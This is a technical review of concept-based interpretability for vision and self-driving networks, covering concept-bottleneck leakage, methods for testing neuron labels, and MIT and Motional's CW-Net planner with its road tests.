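Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found early evidence of leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. They trained ten x-ray models, each with one of the ten findings, and compared them with models that received the finding's true value. The models given true values predicted the grade with typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained single-finding models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 reached with all ten findings. Their scores predicted the grade better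 than the findings they stood for, so the scores must have carried extra information.

Models trained sequentially or independently stayed much closer to the true values, which suggested that joint training caused the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training leaks too. They used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct value for both concepts was therefore always "no", which could not help tell odd digits from even ones. They trained the concept part first, without any information about odd and even, and then trained the decision part on its scores. The decision part still told odd from even 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

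The extra accuracy came from small differences between scores. A concept score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so a digit that looks slightly more like a 4 than another may get a slightly higher score. Together, the two scores preserved enough of the digits' arrangement to help separate odd from even. A driving network might likewise give crates a slightly higher "stopped vehicle" score than an empty road, even if nobody trained it to, and the decision part could learn to use that difference to decide when to brake.

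Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another test, the right answer depended on three unrelated yes-or-no properties, but the bottleneck had scores for only two. A network given the true values of those two ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained bottleneck did so 99.9% of the time, and each of its scores partly predicted the missing property. Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not help, because it did not reliably pick up the missing property and the other two scores still mixed properties together.

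### Why random concepts can work

If scores contain so much information besides their concepts, high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are any good. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for the common design in which the concept layer and the decision layer are both linear.

Suppose a network's last layer has two neurons, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and two "concepts" are defined with arbitrary names and weights: "banjo" = *a*₁ + 2*a*₂ and "Tuesday" = 3*a*₁ − *a*₂. The decision layer can recover both neurons' values exactly, since *a*₁ = ("banjo" + 2 × "Tuesday")/7 and *a*₂ = (3 × "banjo" − "Tuesday")/7. It can therefore make any decision that a linear layer could make from the neurons, but an explanation would attribute that decision to "banjo" and "Tuesday".

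For *d* neurons and *k* concepts with random weights, the expected squared error in copying a linear decision with weights *w* is at most

*E*(*k*) ≤ *c* (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖² for *k* < *d*, and 0 for *k* ≥ *d*

where *c* depends on how widely the activations vary. The limit falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as neurons. The ImageNet model of De Santis and colleagues has 2,648 concepts for a layer of 2,048 neurons, so without a further restriction its accuracy would reveal nothing about its concepts.

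The restriction limits each decision to a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues count the nonzero weights per class in the decision layer and compare methods at the same count. But with three classes and five weights each, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts, which may be too few to cover both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. De Santis and colleagues therefore count how many concepts are needed to make up 95% of the total contribution to each prediction. They hold the average at five in the comparison above.

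De Santis and colleagues then replaced the concepts with random words, the control that the theory calls for. With random words, the original VLG-CBM matched the accuracy of the unrestricted bird network using only one or two concepts per prediction. This happened because VLG-CBM labels images by assigning each concept to certain classes and checks for it only in images of those classes, so a concept assigned to a single species becomes almost another name for that species. A driving dataset would have the same fault if annotators marked "cyclist" only in scenes where the car braked. When the researchers removed this link between concepts and classes for their comparison, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts.

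With their own method, real concepts did clearly better than random words when three to five concepts contributed to a prediction, but the two performed similarly at ten or more. Even at five, random words did far better than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

### Attempts to stop the leak

Independent training is the simplest remedy. The decision part learns from correct labels of 0 and 1, so it is never trained on the in-between values that carry extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three schemes that works as intended. On the bird task, its error was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model.

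Another remedy rounds every score to yes or no before making the decision. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. Accuracy was still high with ordinary scores, but rounding them lowered it to about 50%, as it should. Rounding loses the difference between a probable cyclist and a certain one, so the method runs the concept part repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounds each result and averages the rounded results. Averaging without rounding brought the leak back.

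Rounding can't stop every leak, though. Ten yes-or-no answers can still distinguish 1,024 groups of images, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they expected. Rounding also makes the car drive into the crate, because all three scores become 0 and the brake score is −2.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes information that the scores carry about the image during training. It reports less leakage and higher accuracy for both classes and concepts, so removing leakage need not always lower accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the choice of concepts still limits what any such model can achieve.

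Researchers also try to measure leakage directly. If *I*(*A*; *B*) is the amount that knowing *A* reveals about *B*, then a concept leaks information about the decision *Y* when its score *Ĉ* reveals more than its true value *C*:

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) − *I*(*C*; *Y*) > 0

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed this difference for four designs. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a version with probabilistic concepts scored 0.108. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Choosing a model by this number alone would therefore favor ECBM, even though its concepts matter least to its decisions.

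### Rudin's argument and the reply from coverage

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. She argued that when the stakes are high, people should build models whose reasoning they can follow instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, she reasoned, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. She also denied that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially where the data already consist of meaningful quantities.

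A bottleneck without leakage partly meets her standard, because anyone can recompute the brake score from the three concept scores. But pixels are not meaningful quantities, and the part of the model that turns them into concepts is as opaque as any other network. According to De Santis and colleagues, one limit of all concept bottleneck models is that nobody has a systematic way to check that a "cyclist" score depends on the cyclist rather than on something that usually appears nearby.

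The main objection, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) makes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, is that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be too inaccurate for anyone to want it. With 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck recognised 47.6% of the birds, while a model that also had 500 unlabelled scores recognised 73.3%.

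He calls leakage benign only if the extra information covers what the concepts miss and stays separate from the values that a correction overwrites. For example, the braking network could get a fourth, unlabelled score with a weight of 2. For the crate, that score might be 1, which would raise the brake score from −1.35 to 0.65. If the engineer then corrects "cyclist" from 0.05 to 0, the brake score falls to 0.5 and the car still brakes.

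Unlabelled scores can make corrections useless, because the network may learn to ignore the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a second decision error to the training loss, computed with every concept set to its true value. The network can then reduce its error by relying on the concepts, and needs the unlabelled scores only for the error that remains. With this term, the model with 500 unlabelled scores became more accurate as he corrected more concepts. Of its five largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were for concepts that were also among the independent bottleneck's top five. The overlap was 2.0 without the extra term, and 4.5 between two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points.

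This is good evidence that the model uses its named concepts much as a strict bottleneck does, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain its decisions. Comparing the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of small ones, and De Santis and colleagues object to leaky models because the top concepts can contribute less than all the others together. In the crate example, the three named scores are all low, so nothing on a safety driver's screen would explain why the car stopped.

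Leaked information can include shortcuts, such as the colour of a cycle lane, that fail in another city. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this safety concern as legitimate but sees it as a problem of neural networks in general. The accuracy argument is still strong for self-driving, since a car that can't brake for crates because of its strict bottleneck is worse than one that brakes without a named reason. A sensible compromise is to record how much of each decision comes from the unlabelled scores, and to use the scenes where they dominate to identify missing concepts.

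### Comparing chosen concepts with discovered ones

Concepts chosen by a person can also help to judge the features an SAE discovers. When two training runs give different dictionaries, reconstruction quality doesn't show which is more meaningful. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) proposes checking whether the dictionary contains the concepts of a bottleneck trained on the same activations.

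The comparison works because both methods learn a list of directions and give each a value of zero or more. All the activations that such a list can build form a cone:

{*α*₁*d*₁ + *α*₂*d*₂ + … , with every *α*ᵢ ≥ 0}

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an SAE has learned the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). If the bottleneck's direction for "cyclist" is (0.9, 0.4), the SAE can build it from about 0.5 of the first and 0.56 of the second, so it lies inside the cone. A "red light" direction of (0.4, 0.9) would need −0.5 of the first. Negative amounts aren't allowed, so the SAE can't build that direction.

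Rocchi and colleagues ask whether a few of an SAE's features can reproduce each chosen concept. They don't expect the two lists to match, since an SAE should also find things nobody thought to name. The number of features has to be small because a dictionary with enough directions could reproduce anything, including concepts the network doesn't have. They therefore measure how many features each concept needs and whether those features are active on the same images as the concept, and they show that no single measure is enough.

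In their experiments, the match depended on the dictionary size and on how many features could be active at once, and was best at an intermediate level of sparsity. An engineer could use this to choose the settings of an SAE for a driving network. But the bottleneck is an imperfect reference. If its "cyclist" score also carries information about crates, an SAE that cleanly separates cyclists from crates could look worse than one that mixes them.

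### Predicting a driver's next manoeuvre

Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, built a concept bottleneck for driving video. It predicts which of seven manoeuvres a human driver is about to make: going straight, turning left or right, changing lane to the left or right, slowing or stopping, or making a U-turn. The prediction must go through scores for 17 explanations, such as "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection" (the ego-vehicle is the car with the cameras).

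The 1,568 clips, each 7 to 15 seconds long, were chosen from an existing dataset. Each combines a view of the road with a recording of where the driver is looking. Annotators watched each clip and chose one or more of the 17 explanations and one of 15 descriptions of the driver's gaze. The explanations are therefore an observer's account of the driver's reasons, which may differ from the driver's own.

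"Nearing" can't be read from a single image, so the bottleneck needs information from several frames. The network divides both videos into small blocks of space and time and groups similar blocks before computing the explanation scores. The distance between a block and the centre of a group combines differences in appearance, position and time:

distance = α × appearance + β × position + γ × time

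A vehicle that stays ahead for several seconds can then form one group instead of dozens of separate patches. The model computes 17 explanation scores from these groups, and a linear layer turns the scores into a manoeuvre. Karuppasamy and colleagues report that video transformers gave more interpretable results in this design than convolutional networks.

The design has two weaknesses. First, it uses joint training, the scheme in which Margeloiu and colleagues found the most leakage. Second, its most frequent explanation, "a left turn coming ahead", nearly names one of the manoeuvres, so an accurate score for it may explain little. Replacing the 17 explanations with random words would show how much their meaning contributes.

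Some explanations are also very rare. "Nearing an intersection and traffic light is green" occurs only 15 times across going straight, turning left and turning right. The test set is a tenth of the data, so it would contain one or two of these clips, too few to tell whether the network has learned to recognise a green light. The model also only predicts what a person will do, so a wrong score never affects how the car drives, unlike in the road tests of CW-Net, which attached concepts to a working self-driving system.

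## Checking whether a label is right

A labelling method that picks from a list always returns a label, even for a unit that matches nothing on the list, so an engineer has to test the label before relying on it. People usually start by checking it against the images that activate the unit most strongly, but a label can fit all of those images and still be wrong most of the time.

### Why the top images mislead

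Suppose an engineer runs a driving network on 10,000 images, of which 100 contain a bicycle. A unit fires when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. The unit labelled "bicycle" fires on 80 of the 100 bicycle images and on 300 images without a bicycle.

| | Unit fires | Unit doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No bicycle | 300 | 9,600 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of bicycle images on which the unit fires, here 80/100 = 80%. Precision is the share of images it fires on that contain a bicycle, here 80/380 = 21%. If bicycles cause the strongest activations, the top 20 images may all show bicycles, and an engineer who looks only at those won't see the 300 images of motorcycles, prams and railings further down.

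Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often labelled neurons respond to images outside their label. They used 64 neurons that they had labelled with Concept Induction in a scene classifier, and searched Google Images for the labels to get test images. They counted the images that activated each neuron at all, and those that activated it above 20%, 40% or 60% of its highest recorded activation.

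| Label | Images with the concept: any activation | Other images: any activation | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper, one neuron | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper, four neurons together | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

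The neuron for central reservations, the strips that divide two directions of traffic, was active on 85% of the images without one. Requiring several neurons to be active together removed most of the false alarms for skyscrapers but also missed more real ones. A higher threshold has the same trade-off.

Dalal and colleagues define a neuron's error margin as the share of images without the labelled concept that still activate it, and treat this as the chance that a detection is wrong. For a rare concept, that chance can be much higher than the error margin. The bicycle unit fires on 300 of the 9,900 images without a bicycle, so its error margin is 3%, but 79% of its detections are wrong. To estimate how often a detection will be wrong in use, an engineer also needs to know how common bicycles are on the roads where the car will drive.

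### Testing on new images

The simplest check is to test the label on images not used to choose it. With driving video, the engineer should use each journey either to choose the label or to test it, not both, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

Dalal and colleagues ran such a check on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the collection their classifier was trained on, after paying online workers to add missing annotations. They expected the neurons to respond to other images no more often than before. For "central reservation", the share of those images above the 40% threshold fell from 19.7% to 14.9%. For "crosswalk", it rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, so an engineer who trusted the first estimate would have expected far too few false alarms. Across all labels and thresholds, 72 of 132 comparisons showed a statistically significant fall. The researchers also ran a combined test, but only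 on labels that had already passed, so its favourable result adds little evidence.

The engineer then has to turn the counts into a score, and some scores hide the problem. The label "bicycle" correctly predicts whether the unit fires on 9,680 of the 10,000 images, an accuracy of 96.8%. A label that applied to no image at all would get 96.2%, because the unit rarely fires. Correlation is more informative. If *a*ᵢ is the unit's activation on image *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it isn't, then

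*r* = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) / (*n* σₐ σ_c)

where *ā* and *c̄* are averages, σₐ and σ_c are standard deviations, and *n* is the number of images. A perfect label scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0. Counting the bicycle unit as simply on or off, its label scores 0.40.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for judging labels by damaging good labels. They imitated a label that is too narrow by removing the concept's tag from a random half of the images that had it, and one that is too broad by adding the tag to random images until twice as many had it. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five did so consistently: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

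Most failures came from rare concepts. When a concept was present in more than 10% of the inputs, nearly every score fell if the label was too broad. The exception was the share of top images that fit the label. It never fell in this test, because top images that all show bicycles also all show vehicles.

Of the five scores, correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones in tests on units with known functions. Cosine similarity was a close second, but it also depends heavily on the unit's average activation, which has nothing to do with the label.

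### Generating images from the label

Collecting real images for every label is slow, and the test set may contain no example of "cyclist carrying a ladder". *CoSy* generates the images instead. An image generator draws pictures of the label, the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and two scores compare the unit's activations:

AUC = share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the photograph does

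MAD = (average on generated pictures − average on photographs) / standard deviation on photographs

The researchers first tried the method on 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers. The correct label for an output neuron is the name of its category. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 and random labels 0.44 to 0.49; guessing would give 0.5. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same categories did, but the two ranges of activation largely overlapped.

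They then compared labelling methods on neurons one layer earlier, where nobody knows the right labels. Across six networks, average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, and 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. INVERT had an advantage because it uses AUC to choose the category that each neuron best separates from the others. MILAN scored lower partly because an image generator can't draw some of its labels, such as "nothing" and "similar patterns". Scores were generally lower in the earlier layers of the one network tested layer by layer.

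*CoSy* is a common benchmark, and *LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method, uses it. But it is biased towards labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to every bicycle, pictures of a "red racing bicycle" will activate it just as strongly, so the narrower label scores as well as the correct one. When Oikarinen and colleagues made labels too narrow, the AUC that *CoSy* uses fell for only 53% of units, and MAD fell for 60%. An engineer can partly make up for this by also generating pictures of similar things that the label doesn't cover. If pictures of motorcycles also activate the "bicycle" unit, the label should probably be broader.

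A stricter version counts only strong responses. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of generated pictures that activate a neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" reached 98% and "small round beards" only 26%, although both labels came from the neuron's top images. The full method averaged 86% on ResNet-50, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, but the 86% leaves out labels that failed the check. Without the checking step, the method reached 73%, which is a fairer measure of its first guesses.

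The generator also has to produce images like those the network normally receives. The method averaged 75% on a network for satellite images and 84% on one for ordinary scenes. Pictures from a text-to-image model may likewise look quite different from those taken by a wide-angle car camera in the rain, so a low score could result from the pictures rather than a wrong label.

### Predicting activations from the label

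Another check is to predict the unit's activations from its label alone. Researchers often use a model to make these predictions, since it can easily process thousands of images, and then correlate them with the real activations.

In one such test, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the vision-language model SigLIP to estimate how well each label fitted each image. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, they used these estimates to compare methods on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

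| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Linear Explanations fits labels to the whole range of a neuron's activations instead of only the highest. It can also combine concepts, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". With these combinations, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.4 across many networks, twice that of earlier methods. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so a correlation of 0.4 leaves about 84% of the variation in a neuron's activations unexplained.

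Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the features of sparse autoencoders in a similar way:

1. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model describes the texture, shapes and colours in every square.
2. A language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate a feature, together with the activation in each square, and proposes a label.
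3. The language model then reads captions for ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random, and predicts the activation in each square from the label.
4. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

They repeated this for 27 combinations of SAE design, image model and dataset, and the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When they shuffled the captions in one set-up, the score dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on what was in the squares. All 27 SAEs explained at least 89% of the variation in the activations, so reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to interpretability. Other common measures, such as how similar the learned directions are to one another, weren't closely related to the score either.

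The scores can be too low because the captions lose detail, and a bad caption can make a clear feature look meaningless. They can also be too high because half of the test images were ones the feature responded to most strongly. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled images this way, even correlation often failed to detect that a label was too broad, because the sample included few images that such a label would get wrong.

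To see whether people would agree with the language model, Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 people the same task for two features, "branches" and "water". Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 images, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. This supports using the model as a substitute for people, but two features are too few to be sure.

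### Asking people

People can also check labels directly, if they see more than the top images. Oikarinen and colleagues showed online workers a label and 15 images at a time, and asked them to select those that contained the concept. The workers judged 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with labels from five methods and neurons from two networks. The researchers then estimated the correlation between the workers' answers and each neuron's activations.

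Having three people judge every image in the dataset would have cost about $600 per pair. A small random sample would be cheaper but would contain hardly any bicycles. The researchers therefore used SigLIP to favor images likely to be informative, mainly those that strongly activated the neuron and seemed to contain the concept. To correct for this, they gave such images less weight, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw counted a tenth as much. With 90 images per pair and two workers per image, the cost fell to $0.72 per pair.

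The other difficulty is human error. The workers' answers were wrong about 13% of the time. In the 10,000 driving images, a single worker with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of the 100 bicycles, but would also mark about 1,290 images without one. Even two workers who both answer "bicycle" are not conclusive. If 1% of images contain a bicycle and the two make mistakes independently, the probability that it is really there is

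(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

The researchers used this formula to combine answers. In one version, they replaced the fixed 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image, which made the results more accurate in their tests.

The average correlations were 0.19 for Linear Explanations, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. In contrast, when Bai and colleagues showed people only the top images, Describe-and-Dissect rated higher than CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models describe the strongest responses too specifically and sometimes return a poor label. An engineer who chose a method using Bai and colleagues' ratings would have got labels that read well but predicted the neurons' behaviour less accurately.

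SigLIP helped produce the winning labels and select the images. Linear Explanations still came first when the researchers combined the answers without SigLIP's estimates, so its lead doesn't depend on those estimates, but the choice of images may still have helped it. The workers were not experts, and the test covered only late layers of two networks trained on ordinary photographs. An engineer checking labels such as "cyclist about to merge" might need people who know traffic.

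### Are larger models easier to interpret?

Researchers can also test whether people can understand a unit without a label. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this by showing people the images that activated a unit most and least, then asking them to predict which new images would activate it strongly. It compared nine networks and found that neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014.

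That result is now three years old. Later measurements address a slightly different question, because they test labels, but they don't show a clear benefit from size either. In the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, SigLIP's predictions from the best labels were more accurate for ViT-B/16 than for the smaller ResNet-50. When people judged the images without SigLIP's estimates, the order reversed, with 0.15 for ViT-B/16 and 0.18 for ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in design, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of size. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* also found large differences between architectures and datasets. An engineer therefore can't assume that the units of a newer driving network will be easier to label, and has to measure this for each network.

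### What can still fool the checker

A poor choice of probe images can distort both the search for a label and the test of it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that different probe datasets could lead to very different explanations of the same network.

They also found that many of the concepts in these datasets were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. Suppose a network recognises junctions correctly 95% of the time, but a classifier trained to find "give-way sign" in the same images is right only 60% of the time. The signs may be too small to see, in which case the network probably doesn't recognise junctions mainly by their signs. An engineer can check for this problem by training a classifier for each concept, then set aside any concept its classifier can't learn.

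**As in the effect test, a neuron can have an accurate label without affecting any decision.** Ji and colleagues warn that networks contain redundant neurons whose labels can mislead people about how a decision was made. They base this on earlier research and don't measure how common such neurons are. Their filter keeps a neuron if its 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times its median. This shows that the neuron responds selectively, but not that anything depends on it. Neuron 1 in the small driving network would probably fail the filter, because its highest value of 1.8 is only about twice its median of 0.8. Yet it directly lowers the brake score. Intervening on a neuron is a better test of whether it matters. When Ji and colleagues removed a neuron that responds to cats' eyes, the network became worse mainly at recognising cats.

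Feature visualisations can mislead an engineer about what a unit detects. To make one, an algorithm starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these pictures showed patterns of the researchers' choosing. They added a circuit that distinguishes the artificial pictures from photographs and sends each down a different path, so the unit can behave normally on the road while its visualisation shows something unrelated. They also found that unmodified networks process these pictures very differently from photographs. An engineer can use the pictures to get ideas for a label, but should test the label on camera images.

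Finally, readable features don't prove that the network has learned anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. An automated procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. One likely reason is that text has structure, and random weights preserve some of it. Images have structure too, so even a random layer can contain a direction that responds to vertical edges or to green. As with linear probes, the engineer should therefore repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the driving network. If the labels from the untrained copy score just as well, the score is not evidence of what training taught the network.

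### A checklist for accepting a label

An engineer who wants to rely on a label such as "bicycle" can use the following checks:

1. Test the label on journeys that played no part in choosing it, including night, rain and unusual bicycles.
2. Calculate precision and recall at the threshold the system will use, with bicycles as common as they are on the road.
3. Compare the label's correlation with that of a broader label ("vehicle"), a narrower one ("racing bicycle") and labels shuffled between units.
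4. Look at moderate activations as well as the strongest, and generate near misses such as motorcycles and empty cycle lanes.
5. Have people mark the concept without seeing the activations, and estimate how often they make mistakes.
6. Repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network.
7. If the label is supposed to explain braking, change the unit and check that the braking changes.

If the label fails the first six checks and the engineer can't find a better one, it's safer to leave the unit unnamed. If it fails only the last check, the label may still describe what the unit detects, but the engineer shouldn't use it to explain why the car braked.

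## Concepts in a real car: the CW-Net tests by MIT and Motional

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) puts named concepts inside a real self-driving car's planner, which chooses the car's path. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the self-driving company Motional published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

The preprint of that paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), already described the design and three road tests. MIT and Motional later published their own accounts, MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* and *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), by a Motional engineer who worked on the project. These describe further user studies and a very large training set. The preprint has much more technical detail, but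 its figures may not all apply to the published version.

### From a list of objects to a path

The car's software works in three stages. Perception turns the sensor data into a description of the scene, the planner chooses a path, and a controller steers the car along it. CW-Net changes only the planner. The planner receives a list of the road users that perception has detected, a map and the car's route, but no camera images.

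CW-Net can therefore help explain what the planner did about a cyclist on the list, but not how the perception system recognised a cyclist in the pixels. Its task is easier than labelling an image network, because the objects are already named. Its concepts describe situations rather than objects, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".

In the preprint, the original planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It chooses a path in four steps:

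1. A scene encoder *H* turns the description of the scene into a list of activations, *h*.
2. A generator *G* proposes 146 candidate paths, τ₁ to τ₁₄₆.
3. A second encoder *E* combines the scene with each candidate path, giving a separate list of activations *z*ᵢ for each path.
4. A reward layer *R* turns each *z*ᵢ into a single number, the reward *r*ᵢ, which estimates how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do.

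The car follows the path with the highest reward:

*r*ᵢ = *R*(*E*(*h*, τᵢ))

If the car stops on an apparently clear road, an engineer can see that a stopping path had the highest reward. But the reward is computed from unnamed activations, so the engineer can't see what made stopping look like what a human driver would do.

### Replacing the last layer

CW-Net removes the reward layer *R* and puts two new layers in its place. A concept classifier *C* turns the activations for each path into concept scores, and a new reward layer *R*′ computes the reward from those scores alone:

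*r*′ᵢ = *R*′(*C*(*E*(*h*, τᵢ)))

The other parts of the planner stay frozen, meaning training doesn't change their weights. CW-Net is a concept bottleneck added to a finished network, so engineers can use it without retraining the whole planner.

Every candidate path gets its own concept scores, but the dashboard shows only the chosen path's scores. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there are three paths and two concepts, "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) and "close to another vehicle" (CLOSE), and the new reward is 3 × ASV − CLOSE.

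| Candidate path | ASV | CLOSE | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| Drive on | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| Steer left | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The car stops, and the screen shows "approaching stopped vehicle: 80%". If the ASV score were 0.80 for all three paths, the rewards would be 2.10, 2.20 and 1.80, and the car would drive on while the screen still showed 80%. A concept can influence the choice only if its score differs between the paths.

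Training reduces two errors at the same time. The first is the concept error, which compares the scores with labels for the type of scene. Kenny and colleagues used a focal loss, which concentrates training on the examples the classifier gets wrong. In its basic form, if *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the right answer, the loss is

concept error = −(1 − *p*)^γ ln(*p*)

When γ is 2, a common setting, an example with a *p* of 0.9 adds only 0.001 to the error and one with a *p* of 0.1 adds 1.87. This is meant to keep thousands of easy examples from outweighing the few examples of a rare concept such as a cyclist.

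The second is the driving error, a cross-entropy loss that is small when the new reward layer prefers the same path as the original planner. If *k* is the path the original planner chose, then

driving error = −ln(e^(*r*′ₖ) / Σᵢ e^(*r*′ᵢ))

In the table, the error is 0.60 if the original planner also chose to stop, and 1.25 if it chose to drive on. CW-Net is trained to match the original planner's choice rather than the human driver's, so it learns to reproduce the planner's mistakes as well as its good decisions. This suits an engineer who wants to find those mistakes.

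The preprint compares the planner with and without CW-Net on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, in simulations where each decision affects what the car encounters next. The results differed by less than 1% on every measure. This figure compares CW-Net with its own original planner, not with top driving algorithms, as Tomov presents it. The original planner was competitive with the leading entries in the nuPlan challenge, though slightly weak at starting from a stop. Despite similar average results, the two versions could still choose different paths in a rare situation, or the same path for different reasons.

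MIT News reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts. The preprint's figure of 80 hours refers to the driving data for the original planner, so the two figures aren't comparable.

### From prototypes to types of scene

CW-Net developed from an earlier design by some of the same researchers, the prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net). PW-Net also wraps a trained network, but it bases decisions on how closely the current scene resembles particular examples, called prototypes. The idea comes from case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI that solves a new problem by comparing it with past ones. A PW-Net for driving might stop the car because the scene resembles one recorded scene in which a van blocked the lane.

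CW-Net replaces the individual examples with general types of scene. Kenny and colleagues justify the change by saying that types are more robust than single examples and show which part of the training data is influencing the car at each moment. If "approaching stopped vehicle" is high whenever the car brakes for no reason, an engineer knows which training scenes to inspect first.

The change also has a drawback. CW-Net can show that the current scene resembles the training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not what makes them similar. A prototype at least gives the engineer a specific scene to compare with the road ahead. Kenny and colleagues suggest that a future system could use both concepts and prototypes.

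### Three road tests

The researchers ran all the tests reported in the preprint on a closed course or a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by a support engineer and a researcher. The dashboard showed a map with the objects the perception system had detected, the planned path, and the concept scores as percentages. The planner was experimental and, according to Tomov, had notable gaps, so it probably gave the researchers more faults to explain than a finished product would have.

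**Parked cars.** The car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought it was stopping because of the zone, but the screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took over, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell, and the car began to move.

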